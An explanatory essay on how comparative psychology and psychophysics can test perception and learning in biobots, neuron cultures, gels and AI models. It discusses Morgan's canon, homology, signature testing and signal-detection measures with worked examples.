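# Testing for perception and learning in systems without an evolutionary history

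## What is a system without an evolutionary history?

A basal xenobot is a small swimming ball of frog skin cells, and none of its ancestors lived in that form. To make one, a biologist cuts tissue from an early embryo of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, and keeps it in a dish of salt solution. Much of that tissue would have become the tadpole's skin if left in the embryo. In the dish, it closes into a sphere and within a week grows cilia, tiny beating hairs that propel it. Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells*, grew xenobots without gene editing, drugs, scaffolds or sculpting, and found that they swim differently while the dish vibrates at 300 hertz. What evidence would show that a xenobot perceives the vibration, or that it can learn anything?

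Comparative psychology and psychophysics offer established ways to test perception and learning in animals. Comparative psychology studies how behaviour, and the processes that produce it, differ across species. Psychophysics measures how responses depend on the physical properties of a stimulus, such as the intensity of a tone. Researchers developed these fields around humans and other evolved animals, but now apply the methods of both fields to systems that natural selection did not shape in the same way. These include biobots (self-moving constructs built from living cells, such as xenobots, which are made from frog cells), neurons grown on electrodes, responsive gels, robots and AI models.

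### The definition, and a dispute about xenobots

A trait has a selection history if a past process kept it because of what it did. For example, frogs still have hearts that pump well because frogs with such hearts left more offspring. A system without an evolutionary history is one whose present form and behaviour, as a whole, natural selection did not shape, even if it shaped the parts. Xenobots fit this definition, although each of their cells carries an ordinary frog genome. Selection in frogs accounts for the cilia and for the proteins that hold the cells together, but not for the free-swimming ball as a whole.

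The makers of xenobots disagree about how much of the behaviour is new. *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2023) includes separate commentaries by four of them. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, writes that there has never been selection for a working xenobot. Sam Kriegman, a roboticist, notes that young tadpoles glide the same way and at the same speed, and sees no sign that xenobots as a whole use their senses to guide their movement. Douglas Blackiston, who built the early designs by hand, compares the cilia and muscles to "windup toys". He adds that biologists have known for decades that ciliated tissue moves, and that the data do not support press reports of cognition.

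These positions are compatible. Swimming is an old frog trait in a new body, so it is weak evidence of what the new body can do. The response to vibration, which Pai and colleagues reported two years later, is a better candidate for something new because embryos of the same age did not show it, although the embryos were under an anaesthetic.

### How biobots are made

The first xenobots, unlike the basal ones, were designed by a computer program. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that imitates selection. It generated random bodies from passive and contracting blocks, simulated each one in a physical environment, and scored it by how far it travelled in ten seconds. It then replaced the poor performers with randomly altered copies of the better ones and repeated the cycle. The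 team ran the program 100 times from different starting populations and discarded designs that failed under random disturbance or could not be built. They made the chosen design from frog cells, carving the tissue with forceps and a fine cautery wire and embedding heart-muscle precursors where the design required contraction. They also suppressed the cilia, so that only muscle pushing against the dish could move the body.

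Six xenobots built to one design tended to travel in the direction that the simulation predicted, and they travelled much less when the team turned them upside down. Their shape therefore has a kind of selection history, because a program selected it for the distance it covered in simulation. But the program never selected for sensing or learning, and basal xenobots don't have even a simulated selection history.

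Anthrobots are the human counterpart. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes how they were grown from single cells of the adult human airway, again with the genome unedited. Each cell multiplied inside a gel for two weeks and formed a hollow ball with cilia facing the cavity, as they would face the airway in a lung. The team then dissolved the gel and moved the balls into a liquid in which they could not stick to the dish. Within about a week the tissue rearranged itself so that the cilia faced outward, and many of the balls began to swim. They measure 30 to 500 micrometres across, move at 5 to 50 micrometres a second and live for 45 to 60 days. About half of the 2,281 balls the team followed never moved, although most of those had cilia.

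Neurobots are biobots with a nervous system. *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks* (Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes how to make them from frog tissue. Cells from the same region of the embryo turn into nerve cells if they are kept apart for three hours or more, and a freshly cut piece of that tissue stays open like a bowl for about half an hour before it closes. The team kept cells apart for three hours, let them clump together again, and placed a clump in the bowl. Inside the closed ball, the clump grew into neurons, which sent fibres to one another and towards the surface. Neurobots were larger than biobots without neurons, and they moved more and in more complex ways. As a control for size, the team implanted cells that had been apart for less than half an hour and so did not become neurons; these constructs were no bigger than ordinary biobots.

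No two neurobots had the same wiring. Basal xenobots vary too. Pai and colleagues found that for 96 per cent of genes, activity differed more between batches of xenobots than between batches of embryos. They interpret this variation as the cells adjusting to a body that evolution had not prepared them for. But they compared only three batches of each, and cutting tissue by hand also adds variation. Whatever the cause, an experimenter cannot assume that one biobot represents others in the way that a laboratory rat represents its strain.

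### From evolved parts to none

Neurons grown in a dish are evolved parts in a new arrangement. *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) reports that human forebrain organoids, millimetre-wide pieces of brain-like tissue, processed touch data from Braille characters with up to 83 per cent accuracy when researchers combined several of them. Neurons' capacity to change their connections with use has a long selection history in brains, but their attachment to a Braille sensor is new. If such a culture learns something, the result may depend a good deal on the cells' evolved properties.

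A responsive gel swells, shrinks or stiffens as its surroundings change. Selection can't explain what it does, because none of its parts were selected for a function. Some chemists still take the possibility of cognition without life seriously. *Wetware network-based AI* lists observable signs that might qualify a network of chemical reactions as minimally cognitive, such as keeping its organisation when disturbed.

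AI models have no naturally selected parts either, but they do have a history that shaped them for performance. Engineers choose the architecture, and training then adjusts the model's numerical settings over many steps to reduce errors. As with the simulated xenobots, the features that remain at the end are there because of how they affected a score. Language models have a further link to evolution because they train on text written by humans, who did evolve.

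| System | Parts with a selection history | What gave the whole its form |
|---|---|---|
| Basal xenobot | Frog skin cells | Self-assembly outside the embryo |
| First xenobots | Frog skin and heart-muscle cells | Simulated evolution, then carving by hand |
| Anthrobot | Human airway cells | Self-assembly from one cell |
| Neurobot | Frog skin cells and neurons | Self-assembly around an implant |
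| Neurons on electrodes | Animal or human neurons | Growth in a dish, with connections that experimenters choose |
| Responsive gel | None | Chemical synthesis |
| Robot | None | Engineering design |
| AI model | None | Engineering design and training |

*Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* describes research on what biologists call minimal or basal cognition, which looks for memory, learning and decision-making in organisms without neurons, such as slime moulds, plants and bacteria. These organisms do not belong in the table, because each descends from ancestors that lived in much the same form and faced much the same problems. A biologist who wants to know what a slime mould can detect can therefore start with what slime moulds have needed to detect.

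A biobot lacks that starting point. In *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, a guide to behavioural testing for bioengineers, Abramson and Levin (2021) warn that neither a construct's ancestry nor its resemblance to familiar animals will reveal what it can learn. They write that knowledge of the component cells suggests which stimuli to try first, and that after that researchers choose stimuli largely by trial and exploration.

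### What the two fields measure

A stimulus is any event or condition that acts on a system, and a response is what the system does because of it. Comparative psychologists vary the stimulus and record the response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the example of crows that drop nuts on roads. To learn whether the birds use cars as nutcrackers, an experimenter compares how often they drop nuts when cars are approaching and when none are, accounting for the season, the time of day and the distance to the nearest nut tree. A difference would show that cars affect the crows' behavior, but not how the crows came to behave this way. The field is mostly concerned with such questions of mechanism. Its larger disputes, according to *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, include whether other species recall past events, plan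 ahead or understand the mental states of others, and whether simpler explanations are enough.

The basic quantity in psychophysics is the threshold. CUNY's *psychophysical methods* defines an absolute threshold as the smallest amount of stimulus energy that a subject can detect; a discrimination threshold is the smallest difference that a subject can tell apart. In *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019), a collection of short statements by eleven researchers, the vision scientist David Brainard distinguishes subjective from objective methods. In subjective methods, people rate or match how things look to them. In objective methods, each trial has a correct answer known to the experimenter, and the data show how reliably the subject's responses separate one stimulus from another. Only objective methods could work on a xenobot, which can't give ratings, but by Brainard's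 account they are limited in what they reveal about how things appear.

### Sensing, perception, learning and cognition

Sensing is the least demanding of these terms. A system senses a stimulus if the stimulus changes some part of the system and that change affects what the system does. A thermostat senses temperature in this way. Perception also requires the response to depend on the object or property in the world, and not just on the energy that reaches the sensor. A person who sees a white page as white in both sunshine and candlelight perceives its colour, although the light entering the eye is very different in the two cases.

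Learning is a lasting change in behaviour that comes from experience. Abramson and Levin divide it into non-associative and associative learning. Non-associative learning involves a single kind of event, as in habituation, where a response declines because the same stimulus keeps recurring. Associative learning links events. In classical conditioning, a dog that hears a bell before each meal comes to salivate at the bell. In operant conditioning, behaviour changes because of its consequences, as when a cat gets out of a puzzle box faster each time because certain movements have opened it before. A lasting trace of a past event counts as learning only if it changes behaviour. Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues (2021), in *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines*, gave xenobots a protein that changes permanently under one wavelength of light, so that a microscope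 can later reveal the exposure. Such a record need not change what the xenobot does.

Researchers disagree most about the term "cognition". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts a broad definition from the comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth, who defines it as the mechanisms that let animals "acquire, process, store and act upon information from the environment". This definition includes perception and learning, and only the word "animals" excludes a biobot or a computer. In *What is cognition?*, the psychologist Richard Byrne takes a similarly broad view. Lars Chittka, who studies bees, objects that broad definitions let authors make fashionable claims about intelligence in plants and ant colonies when the evidence shows only some form of information processing. Chittka reserves the word for something closer to thinking, which goes beyond reacting to current input, but admits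 that no clear line separates it from simpler processes. The philosopher Tim Bayne sets a stricter condition, that a creature must have concepts it can recombine freely and can use when the thing they stand for is absent.

If a xenobot habituated to vibration, it would have cognition by Shettleworth's definition, provided the definition is extended beyond animals, but not by Bayne's, even if everyone agreed on what was observed. Philosophers have long looked for a "mark of the cognitive" that would decide such cases, but Facchin argues in *Why can't we say what cognition is* that no one can identify one given the present state of cognitive science. Experiments can still determine whether the xenobot habituates.

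### Conscious experience and moral status

None of these definitions mentions feeling. Byrne says that cognitive processes count as cognitive whether or not they are conscious, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* observes that researchers studying basal cognition catalogue sensing, memory, learning and decision without requiring felt experience. A short computer program can adjust its behaviour in response to rewards, but few people would conclude that it feels anything. Evidence that a system perceives or learns is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it has felt experience.

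It still bears on moral status, meaning whether a thing matters for its own sake when people decide how to treat it. Many accounts base moral status on the capacity to suffer or to enjoy. Nobody can observe that capacity directly, so the case for it in animals rests partly on behaviour, including what an animal detects, what it learns to avoid and what it will give up to do so. Abramson and Levin similarly call learning capacity fundamental to the ethics of organoids and synthetic organisms, because it helps establish how sophisticated their behaviour is.

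A rat that behaves this way also has a brain and an ancestry much like our own, and these are part of the evidence. A biobot or an AI model that passed the same test would have less of that support, or none. The choice of words can hide this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions in its discussion of AI that terms such as "awareness" may already imply that their subject is owed moral consideration. A researcher who uses such a term for a narrower, technical property can seem to have shown more than the experiment did.

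## Which inferences about animal minds depend on evolution?

Western scrub jays hide food and return for it later. If another jay watches, they may come back alone and move the food somewhere else. The jay may understand that the onlooker knows where the food is and may steal it, or it may only have learned that food hidden in company tends to disappear. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina, in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, describe a third explanation, from Elske van der Vaart and colleagues, in which company stresses the bird and stress makes it hide and re-hide more food. Van der Vaart's team simulated a bird that worked this way, and its behaviour matched that of real jays in the laboratory.

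Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several hypotheses and doesn't show which is true. A failed prediction can leave the same kind of doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that after some chimpanzees failed tests of whether they understand what others see, researchers blamed the tests' design and kept the hypothesis.

Evolutionary history helps researchers choose between explanations that fit an animal's behaviour equally well. Before any experiment, they can judge some mechanisms more likely than others from the animal's relatives and the problems its ancestors faced. For a xenobot, a gel or an AI model, some inferences keep more of this help than others.

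### Homology

Two traits are homologous if both derive from the same trait in a common ancestor. Humans and chimpanzees, for example, both use tools, and their last common ancestor lived six to eight million years ago. If both species inherited the ability from that ancestor, they probably inherited much of the mechanism too, so findings about one species are evidence about the other. We can't make this inference between a human and a gel, because they have no common ancestor.

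Biobots are a mixed case. The neurons in a neurobot have the same ancestry as those in a frog, so a biologist can expect them to fire and form connections in much the same way. But a frog's behaviour also depends on how its neurons connect to each other and to its body, and a neurobot has neither those connections nor that body.

Figdor (2022), in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, argues that cognitive scientists should classify cognitive abilities by descent, as comparative biologists classify body parts. A bird's wing and an insect's wing both produce lift, but they are different parts because they evolved separately. By the same reasoning, a gel that stored information and used it later would not have the ability that psychologists call memory in rats. Someone who classifies abilities by what they do would say that the gel and the rat both have memory. The two ways of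 classifying are compatible with the same description of what the gel did, but only classifying by descent gives a principled reason to doubt that findings about rat memory apply to the gel.

Some artificial systems have a substitute for common descent. If engineers train two language models from the same base model, both start with the same numerical settings. Researchers who find a mechanism in one can then reasonably guess that the other has it too, although the later training may have changed it.

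### Convergence and function

Distantly related lineages can evolve similar traits because they face similar problems. Biologists can therefore reason from a problem to a likely solution. Scrub jays hide both perishable and durable food, so a jay would benefit from remembering what it hid, where and when, an ability psychologists call episodic-like memory. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested for it in 1998 and found that jays stopped searching for worms that had been hidden too long to be fresh. Cuttlefish also live with an uncertain food supply and appear to keep track of what they ate, where and when. Their ancestors separated from those of jays more than 550 million years ago, so if both have the ability, it probably evolved twice.

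This kind of reasoning has critics even when applied to animals. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that convergence is harder to establish than homology. Animals and their environments change together, so the problems an animal faces today may not be the ones that shaped its mind, and researchers seldom know what constraints its ancestors faced. In *Where Is the Cognizing in Comparative Cognition?*, Mercado adds that it is difficult to show that a cognitive ability has dedicated circuits, or that those circuits first evolved for that purpose. In *Differences Teach Us More Than Similarities*, Reber wants the field to put less weight on convergence and more on evolutionary relationships.

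A basal xenobot has no past survival problems from which we could infer its abilities. It swims, but swimming never helped an earlier xenobot survive, so its swimming gives no reason to expect it can also find its way.

When a system has been optimised, researchers can use its objective partly in place of the problems that an animal's ancestors faced. For a language model, they can ask which abilities would have reduced its errors in training. Developers can record the objective and the training data exactly, whereas biologists have to reconstruct ancestral environments from scattered evidence. But a model can reach the same score through different internal processes, so the objective helps researchers decide which abilities to look for and is much less useful for explaining how those abilities work.

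### What goes with what

In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed that rats learn some connections much more readily than others. They let thirsty rats drink flavoured water from a spout, and each lick set off a flash of light and a click. They made some of the rats ill with X-rays or a toxin, and gave others electric shocks. In separate tests, they then offered the rats flavoured water without the light and noise, and plain water with them. The rats that had been ill avoided only the flavoured water, while the shocked rats avoided only the plain water that came with light and noise.

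Each cue worked as a warning for one group, so the rats could evidently sense both, and each outcome was strong enough to teach them something. Their learning depended on which cue was paired with which outcome. The usual explanation is evolutionary: for the ancestors of rats, illness often came from something they had eaten, while sights and sounds warned of injury from outside.

An experimenter can use a familiar animal's way of life to guess which combinations will work. Abramson and Levin ask how anyone could know what matters to a creature without "eons of evolutionary pressure" behind it. They recommend that laboratories build a shared catalogue by testing stimuli such as light, vibration and magnetic fields at a range of intensities, recording the reactions in detail and publishing them.

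Recording how a construct reacts to single stimuli does not show which stimuli it can connect, so such records would not have predicted what Garcia and Koelling found. A xenobot that learns nothing when a researcher pairs light with shock might still learn to connect vibration with shock, or light with a chemical. Researchers can address this by testing two cues against two outcomes, as Garcia and Koelling did. Their design does not rely on any assumption about evolution, although their explanation of the result does. If a biobot showed a similar pattern, the chemistry of its cells might explain it. In an AI model, the explanation might be which events occurred together in the training data.

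### Ecological validity

A test has ecological validity if it suits the way an animal lives. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan raised the issue in 1898, after Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in puzzle boxes and concluded that they learned to escape without reasoning. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich recount in *Building a science of animal minds* that Morgan replied that such treatment was "more likely to make a cat swear" than to bring out any reasoning it was capable of.

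Abramson and Levin give two examples of tests that concealed an ability. Crabs held in clamps did poorly at pressing a lever, but crabs in a small box did well. Stingless bees restrained in tubes failed to learn to extend their mouthparts at a signal, while bees in small bottles learned quickly. The tests only had to leave the animals free enough to respond. They didn't have to imitate the wild, since a box is no more natural to a crab than a clamp.

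Mercado argues that some abilities show up only in unnatural tests. In one experiment, a dolphin performed an echolocation task almost without error, day and night, for more than two weeks. Biologists would not have expected this from what they had seen dolphins do in the sea.

Xenobots have no natural habitat for experimenters to imitate. They have all lived in dishes, but selection never adapted them to dishes. Experimenters can still vary the container, liquid and temperature, as others did with crabs and bees, and conclude from a failure only that the xenobot failed under those conditions. Negative results will be weaker evidence than they are in animals, because xenobots have no evolved way of life that experimenters could use to judge whether the conditions are good enough.

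### Morgan's canon and simplicity

In 1894, Morgan published a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that psychologists should not credit an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan's dog Tony could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him lift it by accident and gradually learn to repeat the movement. A visitor who had not seen this might have concluded that Tony understood how latches work.

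According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most people now read the canon as a principle of simplicity. Learning by association counts as simpler than understanding a latch, so without further evidence the psychologist should prefer association as the explanation.

In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick objects that an explanation can be simple in one way and complicated in another. Explaining Tony's trick by association may require assuming many past encounters with the gate, while explaining it by a single insight would require fewer. Morgan himself thought crediting animals with reason was often the simpler explanation, and warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth".

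The philosopher Elliott Sober makes a related point by counting evolutionary changes. Suppose humans and chimpanzees behave alike in some task, and humans are known to use a sophisticated mechanism. If both species inherited that mechanism from their common ancestor, it needed to evolve only once, whereas if chimpanzees use a different, cruder one, two mechanisms had to evolve. Counting changes therefore favours the "higher" explanation, that chimpanzees use the sophisticated mechanism too. Sober concludes that simplicity makes an explanation more plausible only when background knowledge about the particular case connects simplicity to plausibility.

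Fitzpatrick also objects that the canon guards only against overestimating animals. Psychologists can underestimate them too, and for much of the twentieth century many assumed without good evidence that conditioning explained everything animals did. Karl von Frisch spent decades establishing that honeybees dance to tell one another where food is. A lower explanation was available throughout, that bees simply followed the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that if von Frisch had accepted that explanation, the dance language might not have been discovered.

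Fitzpatrick also separates two versions of the rule. Under the stronger version, psychologists should accept the lower explanation when the evidence fits both. Under the weaker version, they only have to hold off on accepting the higher explanation for now. Fitzpatrick asks why the weaker version, though it sounds reasonable, should apply only to higher explanations.

### The historical reading

Fitzpatrick and Goodrich argue that Morgan based his canon on a claim about what evolution has probably produced, not on simplicity. Morgan held that higher faculties evolve out of lower ones, so any given species may not have reached the stage at which the higher ones appear. Higher faculties should therefore be rarer than lower ones.

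Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, defend Morgan's argument, which philosophers have usually thought fatally flawed. On their reading, it assumes that any organism with a higher faculty also has a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. So if a lower faculty already produces some useful behaviour, that behaviour gives no reason to think a higher one evolved as well.

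*Comparative Thinking in Biology* (Currie 2021) treats Morgan's canon as a preference for explanations based on traits that are ancient, and so widely shared, or that evolve easily. It does not rank faculties as higher or lower. One example is the mummichog, a small fish that can flip itself back towards water when stranded. The fish might recognise water, or it might only move towards reflected light. Sensitivity to light is very old in animals, so the second explanation deserves serious attention. Experimenters tested it with tinfoil, which also reflects light.

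These arguments are not persuasive for systems without a lineage. Currie's version depends on how old a trait is in a group of relatives and how easily it could evolve there. A gel has no such relatives, and neither does the swimming ball that a xenobot's cells form, although the cells themselves do. Clatterbuck and Sober's second assumption concerns faculties that selection kept because they were useful. An unusual capacity in a basal xenobot could instead be a by-product of how its cells interact, so the assumption does not cover it.

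The other assumption, that higher faculties always come with lower ones, is not stated in terms of selection, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for machines. A chess program can search many moves ahead without being able to get used to a repeated noise. Morgan could treat "lower" as a guide to what is common in animals, but nobody knows what is common in systems with no evolutionary history. The historical reading therefore gives no reason to favour either a lower or a higher explanation of a xenobot's behaviour.

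### Is there still a default?

The statistical null hypothesis still applies as a default in systems without an evolutionary history. An experimenter testing whether vibration changes how xenobots swim starts by assuming that any difference between the groups is due to chance or to other known sources of variation, and gives up that assumption only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. This assumption gets its special status from the design of experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against giving the same status to claims such as "it is only association". That is a positive claim about a mechanism and needs its own evidence.

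Fitzpatrick proposes replacing the canon with Evidentialism, the rule that researchers should endorse an explanation, whether higher or lower, only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives. The rule makes no reference to ancestry, so it applies equally to a gel and a dog.

Evidentialism does not determine which alternative to test first, but a limited use of the canon can help. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that if researchers already know a species can learn by association, they should rule out that explanation before crediting the species with something more sophisticated. Association comes first because the capacity is known to be present. The same reasoning works for a xenobot in a vibrating dish. Vibration moves the liquid, and moving liquid pushes on the xenobot, so an experimenter should check whether the pushing alone explains the change in swimming.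 Until someone has checked, the cause is unknown, and it would be equally premature to conclude that the xenobot is only being pushed or that it perceives the vibration.

### Evidence that does not need a lineage

Morgan thought the question about Tony could be answered "when we know the whole history of it", meaning how Tony had learned the trick. By this standard, biobots are better subjects than dogs, because a laboratory can film a xenobot from the hour its tissue leaves the embryo. The developers of an AI model can likewise save copies of it throughout training. But knowing how a system developed does not reveal how it works. The neurons in a neurobot form their own connections, and the engineers who train a model do not choose the values of its individual parameters.

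Researchers can also remove or alter parts of a system. Explanations that fit the intact system equally well often predict different results when a part is missing. For example, suppressing the cilia on the first xenobots left only muscle to move them. But interventions can have side effects, such as the increase in size that came with adding neurons to neurobots. In an AI model, a researcher can change a single setting, observe the result and change it back.

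AI models can also be copied exactly. Psychologists can't observe the same rat both with and without training at the same time, so they compare group averages. With an AI model, a researcher can train one copy and leave an identical copy untrained. Using a fresh copy for each test also prevents one test from affecting the next. But testing a thousand copies of one model is more like testing one animal a thousand times than testing a thousand animals, because the copies share the same peculiarities. Biobots vary from batch to batch, so they don't allow comparisons between identical copies.

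### Signatures instead of passes

All of these methods depend on asking a question whose answer would distinguish between the rival explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex Taylor and colleagues argued in 2022 that comparative psychologists pay too much attention to whether an animal succeeds at a task. Too many mechanisms can produce success. Taylor's team recommends looking for signatures, which are patterns of "errors, limits, and biases" that one explanation predicts and its rivals do not.

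Voudouris and colleagues report that Johanni Brea and colleagues built two computer models of how food-hiding birds remember what they hid, where and when. One model replays past events, while the other only links cues about place and time to states such as hunger. Both matched the behaviour of real birds in the laboratory, so passing those tests cannot show that a bird relives the past.

A signature test would look for conditions under which the explanations predict different behavior. If stress makes jays move their food, a stressful event with no other bird present should have the same effect. If they move it because they know what an onlooker saw, they should mainly move the items it saw them hide. A jay that moved everything after a loud noise would fit the stress explanation much better, even though moving the food would not count as success on a task.

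Errors can also be informative about learning. Manuel Baum and colleagues studied how Goffin's cockatoos learn to open a puzzle box by removing a disc, then a bar, and then opening the door. They fed the states of the box and each bird's actions into several learning algorithms, and compared how the algorithms learned with how the bird did. This narrowed down the plausible mechanisms more than the birds' behaviour alone could have. The method requires only a record of what the learner encountered and did, so researchers could apply it to a biobot.

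Signature testing does not remove underdetermination, because someone can always propose another mechanism that predicts the same errors. Tomasello and Call, who study chimpanzees, argue that a single hypothesis covering many results is better than a new rule invented for each one. That standard does not depend on ancestry either. But without a shared lineage, researchers lose a reason to think that two systems with the same signature work in the same way. When a chimpanzee makes the same unusual errors as a human, common descent supports a common mechanism, whereas an AI model may have learned those errors from human writing.

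## How can we find out what an unfamiliar system senses?

A xenobot has to respond to something before an experimenter can study its mistakes. Abramson and Levin recommend a shared catalogue that would list what each construct responds to.

### Building a catalogue

Some constructs have engineered sensors, perhaps for magnetic fields or unusual wavelengths of light, and their makers would test those first. Neurons on electrodes can receive anything that a computer can turn into electrical pulses, even stock-market data. A basal xenobot has only frog skin cells, so light, vibration and chemicals dissolved in the water are reasonable stimuli to try first.

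Researchers should test each stimulus at a range of intensities, because a weak one may have no effect and a strong one may act in an unintended way. A bright lamp also warms the water, so a xenobot that swims faster under it may be responding to heat. Researchers should also record more than one kind of reaction. *Behavioral, Physiological, and Transcriptional Mechanisms of Memory in a Synthetic Living Construct* (Cowing, 2026) describes xenobots whose paths changed after exposure to certain chemicals while their cilia kept beating as before. Researchers who recorded only the cilia would have missed the response.

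Testing so widely produces false leads. Suppose a laboratory tries four stimuli at five intensities and measures five aspects of swimming each time. That makes 100 comparisons, and if the xenobots sense none of the stimuli, about five will still appear significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. The laboratory should therefore repeat any test that gives a promising result, using fresh xenobots. Abramson and Levin accept early experiments without control groups for choosing settings such as intensity, but require controls before anyone draws a conclusion.

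### From responses to thresholds

Once a stimulus seems to have an effect, psychophysics can measure how much of it the system needs. A common procedure is the method of constant stimuli. The experimenter picks a few fixed intensities, from one that should be undetectable to one that should be obvious, presents each many times in random order, and counts how often the subject responds.

Rößler, May and Dähne (2024), in *Biological relevance and methodological implications of unexpected hearing thresholds*, used this method on four captive Humboldt penguins. Each bird stood at a cross inside a soundproofed box. A light marked the start of each trial, and a 0.6-second tone followed on 60 per cent of trials. The bird earned fish by pointing to a round target if there was a tone and by staying at the cross if there was none. For each of nine pitches, the team used five loudness levels centred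 on a rough estimate of the threshold. The levels were 6 decibels apart, a step that roughly doubles the sound pressure.

The results of such a test form a curve called the psychometric function, which gives the probability of a response at each intensity. It usually has an S shape, and a common formula for it is:

P(x) = g + (1 − g − l) × F(x)

Here x is the intensity and F(x) is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate, g, is how often the subject responds when there is nothing to detect. The lapse rate, l, is how often it fails to respond to a stimulus far above threshold, perhaps because it was not attending. If a penguin points to the target on 10 per cent of silent trials and misses 5 per cent of very loud tones, its curve rises from 10 to 95 per cent. Researchers often define the threshold as the intensity at which the curve reaches the midpoint of that rise, here 52.5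 per cent.

Xenobots would also have a guess rate and a lapse rate, though these terms don't imply that a xenobot guesses or attends. If the response is a burst of speed, the guess rate is how often a xenobot speeds up with no stimulus present. A xenobot that has stopped moving will not respond to even the strongest vibration, which counts as a lapse. Such lapses could be common, since Fotowat and colleagues counted 6 of 48 biobots without neurons as inactive over half an hour. If we left out the lapse rate, we would mistake some of this inactivity for poor sensitivity.

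Averaging responses across individuals can also mislead. Suppose one xenobot always responds above a certain level of vibration and never below it, and another does the same at a level ten times as high. A smooth curve fitted to their average would have a long, gentle slope that describes neither of them. Because biobots differ so much, an experimenter should fit a curve to each one's responses before combining results.

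A discrimination threshold is the smallest difference in strength between two stimuli that a subject can detect. In the nineteenth century, the German physiologist Ernst Weber found that people's threshold for weights is roughly a constant proportion of the starting weight. This proportion is the Weber fraction, ΔI / I, where I is the starting intensity and ΔI is the smallest detectable increase. If someone can just tell 100 grams from 102, the fraction is 0.02, and Weber's law predicts that they will need about 20 extra grams to notice a change in a kilogram. The law holds for many senses over a middle range of intensities and tends to fail for very weak stimuli. For an unfamiliar system, the fraction would indicate how much background vibration or light there can be in the laboratory before it hides the stimulus.

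### Separating sensitivity from bias

A subject can respond often because it detects the stimulus well or because it responds readily to anything. When Rößler and colleagues tested penguins' hearing, the birds tended to point to the target more freely once the tones became too faint to hear, so the team regularly went back to a tone they could easily hear. The team also discarded every session in which a bird responded on more than 35 per cent of silent trials.

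Signal detection theory lets researchers measure sensitivity and bias separately. It assumes that each trial produces some internal evidence that a stimulus is present. The amount varies from trial to trial because of noise, but it is higher on average when the stimulus is there. The subject responds whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff called the criterion. A response is a hit if there was a stimulus and a false alarm if there wasn't.

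Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence with the stimulus and the average without it. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the evidence varies. Bias, written c, is the position of the criterion relative to the point midway between the two averages. Experimenters calculate both from the rates of hits and false alarms:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

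c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the subject responds as often without the stimulus as with it. The subject responds readily if c is negative and tends to hold back if c is positive.

Imagine two penguins listening for the same faint tone:

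| | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced bird | 69% | 31% | 0.496 | −0.496 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Eager bird | 84% | 50% | 0.994 | 0 | 0.99 | −0.50 |

The two birds are equally sensitive. The eager bird has more hits, but it also responds on half of the silent trials, and the calculation allows for this. A threshold defined as 50 per cent hits can also mislead, because the eager bird would reach it with a tone that it could not hear at all. Rößler and colleagues calculated each threshold by five different rules, including a 50 per cent hit rate, a d′ of 1 and a d′ of 1.4. Anyone who compares thresholds between studies needs to know which rule each study used.

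The formulas assume that the evidence is equally variable with and without the stimulus. If it isn't, d′ will change somewhat when only the bias has changed. The formulas also can't be used when a subject responds on every trial, because z(100%) is infinite. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of human vision, uses the common remedy of adding half a trial to the empty count. Ten hits and no misses then give a hit rate of 10 / 10.5, or 95 per cent, and a z of about 1.7, while a hundred hits and no misses give a z of about 2.6. A perfect score from a few trials is therefore a poor estimate of sensitivity.

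### Replacing instructions and reports

A person taking a hearing test can be told to press a button when they hear a tone, but an animal has to learn the task from the consequences of its responses. In *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, bees learned which stimuli brought a reward and which brought a punishment, and their choices to accept or reject a stimulus gave the hits and false alarms. In *Frequency Tuning in the Behaving Mouse*, a mouse scored a hit by not poking its nose into a port when it heard a warning tone. The consequences also affect bias, because an animal that gains a lot from a hit and loses little from a false alarm will do well to respond freely.

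Training takes time, even when the experimenter already has a reward that works, such as fish for penguins. Two of the penguins began training in May 2018, and preliminary hearing tests started in March 2020. For a biobot, the experimenter would first have to find a reward. Abramson and Levin suggest looking for whatever the construct "covets" or depriving it of a nutrient. Until someone finds a reward, they recommend mild electric shock, because an experimenter can switch it on and off precisely, whereas a change in temperature lingers.

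All such training assumes that the subject can learn, which is often in doubt. Experimenters can instead use a response the system already gives. To test whether a xenobot senses vibration, they might count any rise in speed above a fixed cutoff during a one-minute trial as a response. A response would be a hit in trials with vibration and a false alarm in trials without it. If a xenobot sped up on 50 per cent of trials with vibration and 20 per cent of trials without, its d′ would be 0.84.

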